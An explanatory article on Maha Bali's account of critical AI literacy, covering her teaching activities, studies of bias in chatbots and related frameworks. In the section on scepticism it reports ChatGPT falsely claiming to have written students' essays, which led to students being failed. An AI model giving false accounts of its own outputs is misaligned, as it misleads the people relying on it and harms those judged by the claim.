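# Maha Bali's "What I Mean When I Say Critical AI Literacy"

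## The post and what Bali means by "critical"

"What I Mean When I Say Critical AI Literacy" is a blog post by Maha Bali, who teaches at the American University in Cairo and helps other academics there with their teaching. It appeared on her blog, Reflecting Allowed, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Sneak Preview* (Conrad, 2023), an essay proposing a bill of rights for students and educators, dates the post April 1, 2023. A San Diego State University web page, also titled *What I Mean When I Say Critical AI Literacy*, recommends the post for its approachable language and its many links to graphic explainers and TED Talks.

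Bali uses "critical AI literacy" to mean the ability to use AI and to understand, question and judge it with attention to power and injustice. She is mainly concerned with generative AI, which produces text, images or other content from patterns in existing material. She wants learners to know roughly how such systems work, notice the inequalities and biases in them, judge when to use them, and write good prompts (the instructions a user gives). Many people were already teaching some of this as AI literacy, the broader term for the knowledge and skills needed to understand, use and evaluate AI. Bali differs from them mainly by adding the word "critical", which she uses in more than one sense.

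### Bali and the argument over ChatGPT

Bali's first degree was in computer science, and for her graduation project she built a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting the connections among many simple units. She later took a PhD in education. She describes this background in Gupta, Atef and colleagues (2024), *Assistant, Parrot, or Colonizing Loudspeaker?*, a study of metaphors for ChatGPT on which she is fourth author. By 2023 she had taught an undergraduate course on digital literacies for several years, and it had covered bias in AI long before ChatGPT. When ChatGPT arrived, she did much of the work of helping her university's professors respond. She did some of her earliest testing at home in January beside her eleven-year-old daughter, who was fascinated but quickly disillusioned.

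Outside Cairo, the debate was mostly about essays. Stephen Marche declared the college essay dead in The Atlantic on December 6, 2022, and three days later Daniel Herman announced the end of high-school English in the same magazine. In January, Kevin Roose argued in the New York Times that schools should teach with ChatGPT instead of banning it. Meanwhile, students could generate passable work with little effort, and the software for detecting it was unreliable. Conrad adds that teachers faced this with little training or support, soon after the upheavals of the pandemic, while the press mocked reluctant teachers as technophobes and technology companies saw education as a market.

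A smaller body of writing, including Bali's post, asked what kind of product ChatGPT was. In January, Time reported that OpenAI had paid Kenyan workers less than two dollars an hour to make ChatGPT less toxic. The same month, Autumm Caines published a blog post on what to do "prior to (or instead of)" using ChatGPT with students.

She also had her own reasons for distrusting the choice between banning and adopting, and these were largely missing from the debate about American term papers. In *Reflecting on Race and AI*, the slides for a talk on June 1, 2023, Bali (2023) noted that ChatGPT was not officially available in Egypt, so people there used workarounds to reach it. It wrote Arabic less well than English, and it made things up or stereotyped more often when the subject was her part of the world. She expected non-native speakers of English to be impressed by its prose and to trust their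 own writing less as a result.

### What "AI literacy" meant before the post

Researchers most often cite the definition of AI literacy that Duri Long and Brian Magerko published in 2020. Gu and Ericson (2025) quote it in *AI Literacy in K-12 and Higher Education*: AI literacy is "a set of competencies" that lets people "critically evaluate AI technologies", communicate and collaborate effectively with AI, and use it as a tool online, at home and at work. Long and Magerko listed seventeen such competencies.

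A year later, Ng and colleagues in Hong Kong reviewed existing definitions and sorted their content into four aspects: know and understand, use and apply, evaluate and create, and ethical issues. With a chatbot, knowing and understanding means being able to explain that it produces text from patterns in its training data, the material it learned from. Using and applying means using it for a task. Evaluating and creating means judging its output and making something with the technology. Ethical issues include fairness and privacy. Most definitions of AI literacy don't require deep technical knowledge or the ability to build an AI system, according to *MAILS -- Meta AI Literacy Scale* (2023), which presents a questionnaire for measuring AI literacy.

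AI literacy already included criticism before Bali's post. Long and Magerko's definition contains the word "critically", and Ng and colleagues give ethics its own heading. But the two frameworks leave the purpose of that criticism open. A firm that compares the error rates of two chatbots before buying one has critically evaluated an AI technology, even if it never asks who labelled the data or whose language the product handles badly. Even ethical questions were scarce in research on AI in higher education. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2019 review by Zawacki-Richter and colleagues, which found a "dramatic lack of critical reflection" on the risks and on the implications for teaching and ethics.

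Bali still used the older work in her June 2023 slides, where she put the four aspects of Ng and colleagues beside a graphic from one of her own blog posts, under a heading about the importance of critical AI literacy.

### Scepticism, justice and critique

Bali distinguishes several meanings of "critical". The first is "critical as in critical thinking, as in skepticism and questioning". The second is critical pedagogy, which for her means attention to "social justice dimensions and inequalities something may exacerbate, reproduce or create". The third is critique, both of a thing's potential harms and of the credibility and accuracy of what it produces. Gupta and colleagues, including Bali, introduce this passage as an account of two kinds of criticality but then quote all three. The slip is understandable, because Bali says critique can come from "a combo of the other two criticals".

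Scepticism is the most familiar of these. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Critical Thinking* entry, the competing definitions share a core idea, careful thinking directed to a goal. A case at Texas A&M University weeks after the post showed what can happen without it. An instructor pasted students' assignments into ChatGPT and asked whether it had written them. ChatGPT wrongly answered that it had, the instructor failed the students, and several seniors could not graduate. ChatGPT had no access to its past outputs and no means of recognising machine-written text; it would also say it had written passages from *Crime and Punishment*. Testing ChatGPT once on a page the instructor had written himself might have exposed the mistake.

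Bali is also sceptical of claims about AI in general. McKinney (2024), in *#LILAC24 Keynote 2*, a live blog of Bali's talk that March at an information literacy conference, records her warning that AI "can't be considered inevitable, beneficial or transformative". But this sense of "critical" adds the least to the earlier definitions, because Long and Magerko's "critically evaluate" already covers most of it.

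Bali's definition of "critical" combines critical thinking with critical pedagogy, the teaching tradition that helps learners question power and act against injustice. Most people trace critical pedagogy to the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire, who objected to schooling that deposits facts in students who have no say in what counts as worth knowing. He wanted learners to examine their own circumstances, ask who benefits from them, and change them. An essay on the London School of Economics (LSE) blogs applies the idea to digital literacy: learners should find out what assumptions are built into a tool and how people might use it to uphold or challenge oppressive structures. By contrast with Bali, Nicholas Burbules and Rupert Berk, in a 1999 chapter that Lake (2018) recommended to an academic mailing list, treat critical thinking and critical pedagogy as separate literatures with different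 favoured authors and audiences.

An example from Bali's 2024 talk shows the difference between scepticism and critical pedagogy. She asked Google's chatbot Gemini for a table of prominent Egyptians with pictures. It found information about Mohamed Ali, the Egyptian historical figure, but illustrated it with a photograph of Muhammad Ali, the American boxer. A sceptical student would notice the mistake and replace the picture. A student with some critical pedagogy would also ask why an American appeared in a table of Egyptians, and how repeated errors like this affect people who learn their own history from AI. Bali's answer, as McKinney reports it, is that AI leans heavily towards white Western knowledge and does less well with knowledge from the global South.

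Her three verbs, "exacerbate, reproduce or create", describe different mechanisms. An AI system reproduces an inequality when its output repeats a stereotype from its training data. Detection software exacerbates one when it wrongly flags the work of non-native English writers more often than that of others, a bias Liang and colleagues reported days after the post. A university creates a new inequality if it allows AI in assignments while only some students can pay for the better systems. Bali makes the question of who loses central. The "ethical issues" of Ng and colleagues could cover all three cases, but that heading would fit a general lesson on privacy just as well.

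Bali also lists critique, which is best read as the activity that scepticism and a concern for justice both lead to. The best reason to list it separately is probably that some harms do not fall, or do not obviously fall, along lines of inequality. Conrad's list of the ethical problems of AI includes environmental damage, surveillance and the use of creative work without consent, alongside the amplification of stereotypes. Critique also includes checking factual accuracy, which a lesson on justice could easily neglect.

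Bali does not use "critical" to mean hostile. Gupta and colleagues quote her in 2023 as wanting students to recognise AI's potential as well as its limitations, and as denying that there is "one right way" to proceed. Concern for justice can also be a reason to use AI. One of her co-authors taught a multilingual student who felt that ChatGPT put him on a par with his white, native English-speaking classmates, and the group warns that using only critical metaphors for AI may hide such benefits. But the same concern for inequality supports Bali's worry about students who stop trusting their own voice. Under her definition, teachers should consider both effects and decide for themselves how to weigh them.

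### The disposition to redress injustice

Bali made the point more strongly a year later in "Where are the crescents in AI?", published on the London School of Economics' higher education blog on February 26, 2024. The title refers to the crescent that typically marks a hospital in the Arab world. In the passage that the blogger Davis quotes, being critical "goes beyond critique and scepticism". It includes subscribing to critical pedagogy and to critical theory, the tradition of social thought that studies domination in order to end it. Bali wants teachers to develop awareness of social justice issues and to cultivate "in learners a disposition to redress them". She repeats the statement in her slides *Approaching Critical AI Literacy for Students and Faculty with Compassion* (Bali, 2025).

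These words are not in the passage from 2023. There, critical pedagogy meant "focusing on" inequalities, which is a matter of attention, whereas a disposition to redress them is a readiness to act. Long and Magerko define literacy as a set of competencies, and a person can have a competency and never care to use it. Dispositions are also harder to observe than abilities, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, can be identified directly, while dispositions can be identified only indirectly. An exam can show whether a student knows that image generators stereotype Egyptians, but it is much harder to assess whether the student would do anything about it.

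The 2024 article made explicit the activism that the name "critical pedagogy" already implied. That tradition had always aimed at action, and in her slides of June 2023, two months after the post, Bali glossed critical AI literacy as "dismantle oppressive systems". The article also shows the kind of question she hopes people will ask. For instance, she asks whether AI tutors will mean that the less privileged get an education without humans while the more privileged keep their human teachers.

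### Bali's definition among the others

"AI" and "literacy" are about as unsettled as "critical". Gupta and colleagues repeat a joke among machine learning engineers that "Machine learning is written in Python. AI is written in PowerPoint." Python is a programming language, and the point is that "AI" is often used as a marketing term. "Literacy" has also had several meanings. In 2004, the scholar Stuart Selber divided digital literacy into functional literacy (operating a tool and getting results), critical literacy (questioning it), and rhetorical literacy (combining the two when making things). Gupta and colleagues place critical AI literacy in this scheme and want students to merge all three without prioritizing any of them.

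Gu and Ericson used Selber's work, among other theories, to sort 124 studies of AI literacy in schools and undergraduate education, nearly all published between 2020 and July 2024. They found three ideas of literacy. Functional literacy might prepare students for jobs that involve AI, and critical literacy might prepare citizens to weigh in on its regulation. The third, which they call indirectly beneficial, covers gains such as a greater interest in science. They also found three views of AI: as technical detail, as a tool, and as a sociocultural force. A course can combine several of each.

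Bali's definition covers much of this grid. It centres on critical literacy and a sociocultural view of AI, but it also includes prompts and appropriate use, which belong to functional literacy and the view of AI as a tool. She asks for the technical basics too. Gu and Ericson counted 88 studies with a functional idea of literacy, 63 of which also treated AI as technical detail. Studies of AI as a tool multiplied from 2023 and far outnumbered the rest by July 2024. Yet relatively few combined the tool view with critical literacy or a sociocultural view, as Bali does, and Gu and Ericson call for more research on these combinations.

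The gap may be wider than their counts suggest, because they classified studies by stated aims and used "critical" more loosely than Bali, whose standard would exclude a course with nothing about inequality. Six of the school courses they describe taught almost nothing except machine learning, but they counted these as critical because the designers hoped that technical knowledge would empower students.

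On the other hand, Bali's proposal was newer to her university colleagues than to middle school computing teachers. Some schoolteachers had been doing something close to what she describes well before 2023. In a workshop that Lee and colleagues reported in 2021, 31 middle school students learned both how algorithms work and how they become biased. Of these students, 87% were from groups underrepresented in science and technology. Tests before and after the workshop showed statistically significant gains in their knowledge of machine learning and their concern about AI's ethics. There was much less evidence of such teaching at universities. The ten studies that Gu and Ericson group under AI ethics all took place in schools, and none involved generative AI.

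Gu and Ericson's review included only peer-reviewed publications, so a blog post could not have qualified. They also excluded work on teachers' own AI literacy, which is a large part of Bali's job. The gap they found is in journals and conference proceedings, and some teachers may have been filling it without writing up their work.

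## The elements of critical AI literacy and how Bali teaches them

Bali lists the elements of critical AI literacy most clearly in "Where are the crescents in AI?", her February 2024 LSE article. Davis quotes the five elements in Bali's order in *Bookmarked Where are the crescents in AI?*: understanding how generative AI works, recognising inequalities and biases within it, examining ethical issues, crafting effective prompts, and assessing appropriate uses.

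Bali's April 2023 post already included four of these elements. It is unclear whether it also listed ethical issues separately. Gupta and colleagues quote what the post says about the word "critical", including its concern with potential harms, but they do not reproduce its list. In a later post, whose opening lines appear in the bookmark collection *Free report Best of TPC*, Bali wrote that she had been developing her model as she gave keynotes, taught and ran workshops. She may have added the separate heading during that later work, although she was already concerned with potential harms in April 2023.

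The heading is useful because a chatbot can be unbiased and still raise ethical problems. Even if its answers were fair to everyone, it could depend on underpaid workers and on writing that its makers took without permission. Students would not learn about these problems from a lesson that covered only the chatbot's answers.

### How generative AI works

Bali expects learners to understand only the basics of how a system learns from data, according to McKinney's account of the March 2024 keynote. She starts by having students play Quick, Draw!, a free Google browser game. She explained why in *Cultivating critical AI literacies with Maha Bali*, a 2024 interview on the Teaching in Higher Ed podcast.

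The game names an object, the player doodles it, and the program tries to guess it from patterns in other people's drawings. It often guesses correctly before the player has finished. Bali explains that most people start drawing an apple the same way, so a circle with a short line is enough. She then asks about "nail". Some students draw a fingernail and others draw the kind you hammer, and the program recognises both because players have drawn plenty of each.

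Next she asks whether anyone had to draw a hospital. The program recognises a building with a cross or an H on it, but not one with a crescent, even when students play in Arabic. The nail example shows that the program can attach two quite different shapes to one word, so the likely reason is that too few players have drawn crescents. Bali suggests that most players live in countries where hospitals carry a cross or an H. Switching to Arabic apparently translates the words on the screen without changing which drawings the program learned from.

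The game also has players draw an angel. Bali's students draw one with wings and a halo, then discuss that, according to Bali, most Muslims believe people should not depict angels at all. More drawings from Muslim countries might fix the problem with the hospital drawings, but not this one, because the problem is asking people to draw an angel in the first place.

Quick, Draw! is only a partial model of ChatGPT because it sorts drawings rather than producing new text. It doesn't show why chatbots hallucinate, meaning that they present false or invented content as fact. In her 2025 slides, Bali tells teachers to treat hallucinations as a normal output of generative AI. A chatbot uses patterns in its training data to predict what is likely to come next, and a likely continuation can be false. Bali's colleagues who teach Arab and Islamic history saw this when they tried chatbots on their own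 course material. The chatbots gave good answers about ancient Egypt, a subject with a great deal of Western writing online. For later periods, the chatbots sometimes credited a building to someone from a different age.

### Inequalities and biases

Bali argues that when the training data contain little from a person's own culture, an AI system makes more mistakes about that culture and repeats more of what outsiders have written about it. A learner should be able to notice both.

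Bali describes a table of Egyptian leaders in which Gemini pictured Muhammad Ali the boxer instead of Muhammad Ali Pasha, who ruled Egypt in the early nineteenth century. She thinks the boxer appeared because far more people look for him online. Image generators make similar mistakes with ordinary scenes. When she asked for Egyptian students going to school, she got students walking through sand with camels towards the pyramids, although Cairo is a large modern city and its schools are not out there.

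To teach the second element, Bali uses a two-step test. She first asked ChatGPT whether a person of one nationality was more likely to be a terrorist than a person of another, and it declined to stereotype. She then asked five tools, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot, to define terrorism and give five examples. Most of the examples were Islamist. One tool gave three such examples, another gave four, and she thinks one gave five.

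A system shows implicit bias when it refuses to state a stereotype but still reproduces it in its choice of examples or images. Developers can train a chatbot to refuse direct questions about stereotypes, but this leaves the associations from its training data largely intact. Bali's slides quote a study by Bai and colleagues, who found that language models "can pass explicit bias tests but still harbor implicit biases".

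Someone might object that Islamist groups did carry out many of the best-known attacks of recent decades, so the examples reflect history. The test can't settle this, because there is no agreed standard for what five fair examples would be. But Bali also wants students to ask which attacks become well known in English and which ones people label terrorism. A teacher could have the class compare a chatbot's examples with a database of attacks, and then look at how the database defines terrorism.

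Both tests are informal, and Bali ran them in 2024. Companies have since released newer models. *Insidious by Design* (2026) provides somewhat more recent evidence. Two academics in South Africa tested free versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and xAI's Grok between September 2025 and February 2026. They chose twelve names that suggest different racial, ethnic and gender groups, and asked each model to complete two short stories about each person. One story began with the person getting out of bed, and the other with the person collecting a school-leaving certificate. They also asked each model four questions about economic development, which brought the total to 112 prompts, 96 of them for stories.

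The story about Nompilo Tshuma, a Ndebele or Zulu woman's name, described her as living in a poor area and motivated by her family's sacrifices. The story about Schalk, an Afrikaner man's name, gave him a plan, a bursary and an engineering society to join. The researchers found the racial pattern in all four models. They also found that women in the stories had rich inner lives while men made plans, and that answers about the world economy left out explanations from the global South.

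The study is small and qualitative. It has only one story for each combination of name, prompt and model, so it is hard to separate the effect of a name from ordinary variation between answers. Nompilo and Schalk also differ in gender as well as race. The researchers call their findings "analytically suggestive rather than definitive". Still, the study supports Bali's point about implicit bias and shows why checking facts is not enough to find it. The story about Nompilo contains nothing false, and the pattern appears only when a reader compares it with the story about Schalk, which any class with a chatbot can do.

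More varied training data would help with some of this. But Bali's slides also quote Jutta Treviranus, who argues that even with full and accurate representation, a system that uses statistical reasoning will still decide against people who are unlike the majority. If Treviranus is right, adding crescents to the data might help a system recognise a hospital, but a student whose writing or circumstances are unusual would still be an outlier.

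### Ethical issues

Bali wants learners to consider how companies make AI and how it harms other people, not just what it produces. She calls the exploitation of workers and the effect on the climate "huge, huge issues". Another issue is consent, since companies trained their systems on people's work without their agreement.

Consent also complicates the obvious remedy for bias, which is to give AI more material from the communities it represents poorly. The slides quote Cardona-Rivera and colleagues on the dilemma this creates for Indigenous communities. A community that shares material about its way of life loses control over it, but withholding the material leaves the systems as Western as before.

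The FLOE Project's *Navigating AI in Open and Higher Education* bases some practical rules on these concerns. It recommends using AI sparingly because of the environmental harm, and rejects it for writing open textbooks, partly because many people never agreed to have their work used and readers cannot trace where an idea came from.

Universities often tell students to be transparent by citing the AI system they used. Bali thinks this can credit the wrong party, because the system is rephrasing what people wrote. Her example is "white supremacy culture", an idea that Tema Okun developed with a co-author who has since died. A chatbot may explain it as if it were general knowledge. When Bali asked chatbots whose idea it was, they only sometimes named the real author.

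This makes a good classroom exercise. Students ask a chatbot to explain the idea, ask for its source, and then read Okun. They will learn that Okun later objected to how people were using the work, which the chatbot's explanation may have left out. A student who cites only ChatGPT has been honest about using it, but has no way to find that objection.

### Appropriate use and the cake analogy

Assessing appropriate use means deciding whether AI suits a particular task for a particular person. Bali teaches this with an analogy to making a cake. The idea came from a conversation with a cousin in human resources about skills that new graduates might lack because of AI. She presented it to her Twitter and Instagram followers on April 24, 2023, about three weeks after the post. Bali's *Cake-Making Analogy for Setting Generative AI Guidelines/Ethics* (2024) contains the full lesson plan.

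Bali first asks when people would bake a cake from scratch, use a mix, buy one from a bakery, or pick up a Twinkie, a cheap packaged cake, at the supermarket. She then compares these choices to ways of using AI for an assignment. Baking from scratch is like working without AI, and using a mix is like getting an outline from AI and filling in the rest. Buying from a bakery is like working closely with AI on the whole assignment, and buying a Twinkie is like using whatever AI produces from the first prompt.

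Which of these a teacher should allow depends on what students are supposed to learn. In a hypothetical first-year writing course that mainly teaches students to build an argument from sources they have read, they would have to choose their claim and write the draft from scratch. An AI outline (the cake mix) might be fine in a biology course, but not here, because this course teaches students to structure an argument. They might use the bakery option for a poster advertising their presentations, since they aren't graded on design. If a weekly summary is so routine that students are tempted to hand in a Twinkie, Bali advises teachers to change the assignment or drop it.

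In spring 2023, Bali's own students used the analogy to draw up rules for using AI. They concluded that they could use it without disclosure to summarise readings, as long as they didn't copy the summary into their work, and to do chores such as formatting references that they had found and would check themselves. They compared these chores to a spelling check and argued that using AI for them didn't matter in courses that weren't teaching language, writing or citation. By that reasoning, it would matter in the hypothetical writing course, where AI summaries of the readings would also be doubtful. Gupta and colleagues note that such differences between courses make university-wide rules on AI hard to write.

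The class also agreed to cite any AI text they used word for word, to verify facts in credible sources, and to discuss deadlines with Bali so that nobody felt rushed. One student, Hassan Aboelela, had said that the more rushed he was, the more inclined he would be to buy his cake. Bali also wants the discussion to cover skill and money, since some students write less easily than others or can't afford the same help.

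The cake analogy has limits, because anyone can taste a bad cake but a student who knows little about a subject may not notice a bad answer. Bali gives the example of a student who wrote about an Egyptian board game on emotional literacy. ChatGPT described it as a game about sugar manufacturing, and the student used that description despite having been in class the day they played it. At the keynote, Bali recommended a paper that calls a chatbot's false content "botshit" when a person uses it for a task. Similarly, when an academic cites a paper that a chatbot invented, Bali thinks the main fault is citing something the academic had never read.

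The Twinkie comparison may also be getting out of date. In the podcast interview, Bali said that she had almost never seen a good student paper that was entirely AI-generated. AI models have improved a lot since then, so teachers can rely less on the first answer being poor. The argument from learning outcomes is safer because it doesn't depend on the quality of the AI's output. In her 2025 slides, Bali asks teachers where AI should not be used in their field "even if it becomes 'good' at it".

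*Issues Surrounding Generative AI Use*, a web page for educators, quotes a passage from the LSE article in which Bali says she expects critical AI literacy to help people resist harmful or inappropriate uses of AI and feel able to use it constructively. The cake lesson is her most practical attempt to teach both.

### Prompts

Bali thinks that writing good prompts is difficult and that students need to know this. She advises learning it by watching someone do it well and then using trial and error, and adds that there are already plenty of free courses. She also tells people to try a tool on their own work, because her experience with her research may not carry over to theirs. Her husband, a doctor, wondered why a tool for reading research papers was addressing him as a layperson. He discovered that it had academic and professional settings, which she had never noticed while using it.

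Prompting is only one element because a better prompt can fix a flaw only after the user notices it. Bonni Stachowiak, who hosts the podcast, once asked an image generator for a picture of her class on a road trip to Harvard. The image showed the professor as a man, so she asked for a woman in her fifties with blonde hair. She showed the new picture to the class and asked what they saw. The young women noticed at once that all the students in it were men, while the young men were still looking for flaws in the pixels.

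Noticing isn't always enough either. An American colleague of Bali's asked AI for a picture of ordinary Egyptian students and specified that some could wear headscarves. The picture he got showed a bearded man in a headscarf.

Writing a prompt is also only the start of the work. In her slides, Bali cites a 2025 study by Selwyn, Ljungqvist and Sonesson of the work teachers do after prompting. They argue that AI in education depends on hidden human labour, which undercuts the industry's claims that it saves work. A course on prompts alone would leave out checking and repairing the output, and deciding whether the task was worth giving to AI.

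### Activities for each element

For teachers who want ready-made lessons, Bali matches each element with materials from the AI Pedagogy Project, a website of assignments and guides for teaching about AI. She adds at least one suggestion of her own for each element, as this table from her 2025 slides shows.

| Element | From the AI Pedagogy Project | Bali's additions |
|---|---|---|
| How generative AI works | A starter guide and a tutorial on language models | Quick, Draw! |
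| Inequalities and biases | Comparing stereotypes across AI tools | Modelling by the teacher |
| Ethical issues | A debate on the ethics of generative AI, or a close reading of a tool's terms of service | An eCampus Ontario resource on the harms of language models |
| Appropriate use | "AI Sandwich" or "A Tale of Two Critiques" | The cake analogy |
| Prompts | Links to outside resources | A self-assessment |

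The table has no row for the inclination to redress injustice, which Bali made part of being critical in 2024. An exercise in the slides for her June 2023 talk comes closer to covering it. Bali asked her audience to imagine that they wanted to make racism in AI worse, and to work out how they would train the systems, write the code, teach about AI and use it in education. Then she asked which of those things they could stop doing.

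## How educators and Bali herself used and changed the idea

Some educators have simply recommended Bali's post. San Diego State University calls it "a good place to start" and thanks a professor, Jessica Pressman, for suggesting it. In a note on someone else's post, the Canadian education writer Stephen Downes advised reading the two back to back. He said Bali extends the definition of "critical", much as the other author extends "AI literacy" to cover regulation, social justice and copyright.

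Waltzer (2025), at the City University of New York, listed Bali's framework with two others in *Critical AI Literacy Interest Group Roundup, April 25, 2025*. One came from a working group at Educause, an association for technology in higher education, and makes separate recommendations for different roles in a university. Patricia Turner of the University of California, Davis, wrote the other. Waltzer wrote that Bali's framework "puts AI literacy into a pedagogical narrative". He linked to her 2024 LSE article rather than the 2023 post, so his readers saw the version in which being critical includes a disposition to redress injustice.

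### Metaphors and Selber's three literacies

Gupta and colleagues quoted Bali's definition and then reworked it. Bali wrote the paper with Anuj Gupta, a doctoral student who teaches writing in Arizona; Yasser Atef, a disabled undergraduate at her university; and Anna Mills, who teaches writing at a community college in California. The paper is therefore better evidence of how Bali and her collaborators developed the idea than of how other people received it.

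Bali and her co-authors used collaborative autoethnography, a method in which researchers treat their own experiences as data and compare them. They gathered metaphors for ChatGPT from research papers, blogs, Twitter, workshops and conversations. One metaphor, "fast food", came from Bali's mother. Another was "fahlawi", an Arabic word for a confident liar or bullshitter.

Each author then answered seven questions about each metaphor on a separate sheet:

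1. What feelings does it evoke?
2. Where does it help people understand AI?
3. What perspective on AI does it encourage?
4. Where is it helpful, and where is it harmful?
5. Is its view of AI positive or negative?
6. What does it reveal about accessibility or equity?
7. How does it portray the relationship between people and AI?

After discussing their answers, they arranged the metaphors on a grid. One axis runs from human metaphors, through animals and plants, to inanimate objects. The other uses Selber's functional, critical and rhetorical literacies.

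"Assistant" is human and functional. It makes a chatbot seem approachable, but it also suggests a harmless servant and hides how the system works. "Colonizing loudspeaker" is inanimate and critical. It refers to the colonial viewpoints in the training data, which chatbots spread widely while appearing neutral. "Clueless intern" is human and rhetorical, presumably because people can give an intern work but have to check it. The grid has more than twice as many critical metaphors as rhetorical ones, so people may find it easier to praise or criticise AI than to describe using it critically. Oddly, the grid lists Bali's cake analogy as functional, although the paper also credits it with making teachers ask which parts of learning matter.

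They disagreed about whether a chatbot's statistical workings made it an imitation of a sentient being. Some thought so, while others replied that nobody could say precisely what produces sentience in people either. They left the question open and want classes to do the same with metaphors. A teacher could collect students' metaphors before teaching anything about AI, have groups place them on the grid, and ask at the end of the term whether the students have changed their minds.

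The paper keeps Bali's scepticism and concern for justice. In her post, these are part of what "critical" means, but the paper uses Selber's scheme, in which critical literacy is only one of three literacies, alongside functional and rhetorical. Rhetorical literacy is the main addition, and it helps with cases like that of Gupta's multilingual student, who valued ChatGPT but had to work out how to acknowledge using it when some of his other professors had banned it. Functional literacy alone or a list of ChatGPT's harms would not have helped him do that.

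The authors did not test whether the exercise improves students' critical AI literacy, and they say their findings may not generalise. The paper also shows why the post's influence is hard to trace through citations. In the accepted manuscript, the only reference for "Bali, 2023" is a tweet from the day she shared the cake analogy, so a count of the post's citations would miss this paper even though it quotes the post's definition at length.

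### Did Bali coin the phrase?

*AI is a wolf in sheep's clothing, says expert*, an Al Majalla magazine interview with Bali evidently from 2023, reports that Kathryn Conrad credits Bali with coining the phrase "Critical AI". Conrad is the University of Kansas English professor who proposed the bill of rights for students and educators. The magazine connects the phrase with a new journal of that name at Rutgers University, and does not report that Conrad credits Bali with "critical AI literacy". It quotes Conrad on why critical AI literacy matters, but not on who invented the term.

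Conrad's essay refers to Bali's post, so Conrad may have credited Bali's account of critical AI literacy, and the magazine may then have turned that credit into a claim that Bali coined the term. The journal probably didn't take its name from Bali, because founding an academic journal usually takes longer than the few months between her post and the interview.

Rutgers also had a guide for instructors by August 2023, Goodlad and Stoerger's *Teaching Critical AI Literacies*. It described the university's Critical AI initiative as one of many groups promoting critical AI literacy. It also recommended Conrad's bill of rights as a way to teach critical AI literacy, which is at most an indirect link to Bali. Educators had been discussing critical digital literacy for years, and several of them could have independently replaced "digital" with "AI". The evidence shows only that Bali published an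 early definition and that some people who used the term credited her.

The Rutgers guide also differs from Bali's framework. Goodlad and Stoerger organise their account around existing harms, including the concentration of money, data and computing power in a few companies that lobby against regulation. They think students can learn critical AI literacy without using AI. For example, an environmental science class could study how much water and energy chatbots consume without opening one. Bali shares many of these concerns, but she wants learners to try the tools and write prompts.

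Critical AI @ Rutgers has since expanded the guide. *Teaching Critical AI Literacies* (2025) covers chatbots marketed as companions and the ELIZA effect, people's tendency to credit a program with human understanding. It includes the case of a family suing OpenAI over a young person's suicide. Like Bali, it rejects the idea that citing a chatbot is enough to make a student's use of it ethical.

### Similar frameworks

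Frameworks that resemble Bali's are easier to find than independent papers that build on her post. Many of the similarities may come from Freire, whom other educators can read directly.

In *Beyond technical skills*, McPhee and Jerowsky (2025), two geographers at the University of British Columbia, use the phrase "critical AI literacy" and draw on Freire's idea of critical consciousness, but Bali is not in their reference list. They propose a cycle in which a teacher explains the task and the tool, students use AI on a problem from their own subject, and the class then discusses the results.

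In a seminar on cities, students used AI to apply Iris Marion Young's theory of justice to current urban problems. They kept their prompts and the output, compared the output with their findings from traditional research, and worked in small groups to look for errors and bias. In a seminar on water management, the instructor provided a prompt that made the chatbot ask students probing questions about their ideas for term papers. The students then criticised both the questions and the suggested topics.

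This covers most of what Bali wants but ties the work more closely to an academic subject. It also puts the main critical discussion after students have used the tool, whereas a description of a session Bali gave at Oregon State University stresses "beginning with questioning the inequalities, biases and ethical concerns". The difference is partly one of emphasis, because the water seminar also discussed bias and ethics at the start. McPhee and Jerowsky call their courses successful but don't measure what students learned, and acknowledge that the instructors had unusual expertise in AI.

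In 2025, Britain's Open University published a more comprehensive framework by Hauck, Moore and Wright, titled *A framework for the Learning and Teaching of Critical AI Literacy skills*. According to Educators Technology's one-page summary, *Critical AI Literacy* (2026), the framework has six components: AI concepts, teaching with AI, creativity, ethics, AI in society, and careers. Teachers are supposed to consider all six in terms of equality, diversity, inclusion and accessibility. The summary does not mention Bali.

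The framework overlaps with Bali's on ethics, bias, prompts and how AI works, and its advanced level includes action for social justice. It covers careers and corporate power more than hers does. In one exercise from the summary, which would fit easily into Bali's course, students run the same prompt in two AI tools, compare the faces, names and dialects that appear, and write two paragraphs about what the tool helped with and whose perspective was underrepresented.

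Carrigan (2026), in *The OU Framework for the Learning and Teaching of Critical AI Literacy Skills*, praised the university for giving staff a list of practical actions for each component. Under ethics, these include checking a tool's privacy, accessibility and copyright terms before using it. Bali offers activities for students, but an institution would need a list like this to turn her general aims into duties for staff.

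More recent research has tried to make critical AI literacy observable. *What does it mean to use AI critically?* (2026) identifies eight "lenses", or kinds of criteria, that students used to judge AI-generated content, only one of which was accuracy. The study also draws on Freire and treats critical literacy partly as asking whether an output should matter for a particular purpose and for particular people. A teacher could use the lenses to see whether a student considers more than factual mistakes. They would be less useful for assessing whether the student is inclined to act on an injustice, the element Bali added in 2024.

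### Care, equity and teaching philosophy

Bali later questioned whether critical AI literacy was enough. By November 2024 she had published a slide deck called "Critical AI Literacy is Not Enough: Introducing Care Literacy, Equity Literacy & Teaching Philosophies", which Teaching in Higher Ed listed among the resources for its interview with her.

In that interview, she said publicly for the first time why her model includes practical use. She had drawn on *A Pedagogy for Liberation*, a book of dialogues between Freire and Ira Shor. They argue that teachers should help people criticise the dominant culture but also teach them that culture, because they need it to survive economically. Bali applies this to AI, arguing that students should know about its biases but also test it until it fails, because people who never do so tend to be very impressed by it.

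She had also come to think that her advice to teachers began with the wrong step. For about a year and a half, she and her department told them to try their assignments on ChatGPT and, if it could do one with a little prompting, to change the assignment or have students do it in class, on paper or orally. She also encouraged assignments based on real experiences, such as a visit or an interview. Students can still get help from AI in writing about these, but it has no first-hand knowledge of what happened.

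But a teacher can follow this advice without understanding its purpose. Bali told Teaching in Higher Ed about teachers who adopt "think-pair-share", in which students think about a question alone, discuss it with a partner and then share their ideas with the class. Some of these teachers leave hardly any time for thinking, and some do the sharing themselves. She expects teachers who don't believe that people learn from experience to mishandle experiential assignments in the same way. So she now asks teachers what they believe about learning before asking how AI fits in.

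Care literacy and equity literacy are part of the same change. Bali wants teachers to become more compassionate and to notice inequities in how they normally teach. Critical AI literacy would not necessarily achieve this. A teacher could know all about biased training data and still respond to AI with oral exams that disadvantage anxious students or those working in a second language.

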